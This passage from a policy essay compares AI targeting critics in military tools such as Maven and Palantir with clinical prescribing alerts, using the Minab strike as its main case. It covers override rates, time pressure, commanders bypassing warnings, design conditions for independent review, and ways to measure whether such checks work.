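To learn from an override, somebody also has to connect the objection, the response and the result. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson says the US military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in particular strikes. If that is true, the military probably couldn't say which objections preceded those strikes either.

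A destroyed school attracts attention that a wrong dose never would, and the changes to Maven show that an institution can respond to a single terrible error. But an institution that responds this way will learn mostly from the errors that outsiders discover. If a missile kills a family in an isolated house and the military records them as fighters, the operator who overrode the critic's objection may go on believing that the objection was wrong.

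### Volume and haste

O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. Feldstein calls the time to review each target "exceedingly small", and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites many analysts who expect more errors as that time shrinks. Overload was the better-supported explanation for clinicians' wrong overrides, and target reviewers seem to face it too at the start of a large campaign.

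The critic accounts for less of the work than those numbers suggest. At the rates in the example, 1,000 nominations would produce between 107 and 135 objections. If each took 20 minutes to resolve, they would take 36 to 45 hours in total, or about four people working one twelve-hour shift each. That is a modest demand on a wartime headquarters, provided it has the staff. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career and that he could barely find people for it by 2017, according to The Decoder. Resolving an objection may also require a new satellite image when satellites are already in demand.

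Many targets are also known long before anyone is in a hurry. The US target list for Iran took decades to compile. A critic could have examined every fixed site on it in peacetime, when a false objection would have done little harm. The analyst's note about Minab was more than six years old when the missile struck.

This would not work for targets that appear during the fighting, and a site can change after the last check. Deptula expects a war with China to involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, and thinks tools like Palantir's would not apply to much of it, partly because the important targets would be far from civilians. A buried command post may be far from civilians, but the claim is less convincing for railways, ports and power stations, which civilians use and often live beside.

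### How easily an operator can override

Like most prescribing alerts, the military tools don't block the user. A blue outline on a map, for example, doesn't prevent anyone from going ahead. Palantir's check is compulsory, but a commander who finds it tiresome could shrink the search radius or leave out a data source, so that no objection appears and no override is logged. Hospitals similarly switch off alerts, usually after a committee has discussed it.

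Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* argues that precision depends partly on whether people have enough time to challenge the software's output. As its title suggests, it objects that nothing forces a halt. More than eight months after Minab, the public still didn't know whether anyone had faced a penalty for bypassing the warnings.

Armed forces are still better equipped than hospitals to make overriding difficult. They have a chain of command, and they already use second approvals that most doctors would find intolerable. Early in the Afghan war, the four-star general in charge of CENTCOM had to approve every bomb, and planners told Deptula that approval for some targets in Syria in 2015 took more than 45 days. So the fifth premise describes a choice that commanders can reverse. But the Syrian delays, like the near-hard stop in Pennsylvania, show that strictness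 causes problems too.

A second approval helps only if the second person is free to refuse. At Minab, senior commanders bypassed the warnings, so sending the objection further up the same chain of command might have changed nothing. The junior doctors in Newton and colleagues' study described the same problem with entering orders that a senior doctor had already decided on.

### When the operator sees only what the critic sees

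Prescribers often have information that the software lacks, but an operator may have only the same database entry and images as the critic. There is then less reason to trust the operator's override, because it isn't based on any extra information.

This should make a good targeting critic more valuable than a good prescribing alert, but it makes objections harder to resolve. A doctor can ask the patient a question or look up a blood result, while the operator can't visit the building and has to wait for another image or another analyst. If neither is available, the operator has to drop the target or guess.

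The operator and the critic can also share a mistake. At Minab, a critic that relied on the target database would have found a naval base and could have objected only to the age of the record. A Democracy Now! interview with the AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf gives a different kind of example. A language model that Israeli forces used to translate intercepted Arabic mistook a word about a payment for one about a payload, which put people on a target list. Someone caught the error, but neither an operator who read only the translation nor a critic that checked the nomination against it would have had grounds to question it.

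This problem is more acute with Maven, because the platform that helps produce nominations now also criticises them. An objection from Maven is informative because the software has found fault despite starting from much of the same data. The absence of an objection is much less informative, and operators may read too much into it. At Penda Health, a third of the visits that ended with a green tick contained a treatment error.

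Operators sometimes have information that the critic lacks. For example, a secret source may have confirmed that morning that a former clinic is now a weapons store. But that reason for an override is specific enough for someone with the right clearance to verify, unlike "military necessity" chosen from a menu.

### Design conditions and their costs

The analogy is strongest for the first days of a war, when staff are short of time and leaders want numbers, and much weaker for a standing list of fixed sites that nobody needs to attack this week. A designer who takes the clinical record seriously would probably want most of the following:

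| Condition | Clinical reason | Cost in targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Object to something specific and show the evidence | Clinicians rightly override most alerts that ignore the patient's circumstances | Needs recent images of thousands of sites |
| Keep the most serious tier short, with someone able to refuse new rules | Every department gains by promoting its own alert | Some real flaws get only a minor notice, which operators will mostly ignore |
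| Check early, and again shortly before the strike | Clinicians resist alerts that arrive after they have decided | Repeated objections to the same target, and more work in peacetime |
| Make re-checking the easy response | Clinicians accepted more alerts when the default was safe and an alternative was ready | Operators may send back targets they could have judged themselves |
| Require an independent person to clear the gravest objections | Soft stops are easy to dismiss | Delay, lost targets, and harm to the forces those targets threaten |
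| Use data that the nomination did not rely on | Checks fail when the record is wrong | Public sources can be mistaken, or an enemy can plant them |
| Show teams the results of their overrides | Unresolved alerts fell at Penda after coaching and individual feedback | Staff time, wider access to secrets, and pressure to tidy records |

The easy response should be to hold the nomination and order a new image, due by a set date. The critic should not offer a substitute target, because the operator would be under pressure to accept it.

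The deadline for the independent reviewer matters as much as the reviewer. In the Shanghai hospital, the software issued a prescription automatically if the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds. A similar rule for strikes would approve a target whenever the reviewer was too busy to reply. The opposite rule, where no reply means no strike, protects civilians but gives commanders a reason to bypass the reviewer once delays build up. A reasonable compromise is to apply this second rule to fixed sites, but let a named commander proceed without a reply against a mobile target that poses an immediate threat. The commander would have to give a written reason, which someone outside the command would read afterwards.

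Independent data would have helped most at Minab. Experts quoted by The Decoder suggest automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending any anomaly to a person. An enemy could label a barracks as a school, but a critic that only prompts a closer look is fairly robust to this, because a false label would lead only to a re-check. If the label removed the target automatically, the enemy would have a strong incentive to fake one.

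### What to measure besides the override rate

As in hospitals, the most important number is the share of real errors that somebody catches, which here means flawed nominations stopped or corrected before the strike. Independent reviewers would need to estimate it from a random sample of all nominations, including those the critic passed. Reviewing only the strikes that went wrong would miss the targets that operators needlessly dropped.

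Such a sample would have to be large. If 1% of nominations are flawed, reviewers would have to read about 5,000 to find 50. A headquarters could supplement the sample with less work by adapting the Leapfrog test for hospitals, which uses fictitious patients with known errors. It could plant flawed nominations in its training exercises and record how many the critic flags and how many the staff then stop. The planted cases should include sound nominations that draw false objections, or staff will learn that every objection in an exercise is right. Planted cases should never enter a live system, where a mistake could lead to a real strike.

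Exercises would also allow the missing direct test. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would see the critic's objections, while for the other half the critic would run in shadow mode and only record them. Comparing how many flawed nominations each group approved would show how much the critic helps, and comparing how many sound nominations each group dropped or delayed would show some of the harm it does. Repeating the test with twice as many nominations in the same time would show how quickly the benefit shrinks under time pressure. Staff would probably be more patient with the critic in an exercise than in a war, though, because they would not fear losing a real battle.

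In live operations, the military would need to record which version of the critic ran, what it objected to, who saw the objection, how long they took and what they did, along with the later damage assessment. It should also log changes to the search radius and the data sources, and any order that waives a check for a whole group of targets. Otherwise a commander could switch the warnings off, and the override rate could fall to zero with no record of why.
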